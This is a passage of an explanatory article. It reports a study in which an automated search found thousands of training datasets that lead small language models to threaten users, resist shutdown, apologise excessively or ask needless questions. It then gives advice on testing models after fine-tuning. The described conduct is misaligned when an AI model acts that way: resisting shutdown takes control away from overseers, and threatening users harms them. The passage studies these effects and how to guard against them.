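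Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets that cause unexpected behaviors, so Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find more. They collected 6,575, typically with about 150 examples each, that increased one of eight such behaviors, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. Many looked like ordinary training data. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. When the researchers trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets increased the same behavior in all five.

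Reading the data did not reliably predict these effects. In a test with 64 of the datasets, 21 machine learning researchers tried to name a behavior that the data caused, and 63% of their attempts were correct. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but it named the behavior that the search had targeted only 57% of the time. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. The pharmacist could therefore approve every dosing case and still not foresee a change in how the model responds to criticism.

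The study doesn't show how often ordinary data has side effects, because the researchers searched for data that had them. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

A company that trains a model on its expanded set should use questions unrelated to medicine to compare the model before and after training. These should test whether it is honest, how it reacts to criticism and whether it stops when told to. They should also include ordinary requests, since a model trained on hundreds of conversations about missing patient weights might start asking needless questions about recipes. One clean result isn't enough, because the effects can vary between training runs. The model also has to retake the seed and held-out tests without the written rules in its prompt,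 because it may not have learned every exception.

Mistakes are harder to undo after training. Cheng and colleagues note that people can't read, compare or reverse changes to a model's weights as they can with text. If the pharmacist withdraws the midwife's case, removing it from the pool doesn't change a model already trained on it. The company would have to go back to the model it had before training, train it again without that case and everything that depended on it, and repeat the tests.
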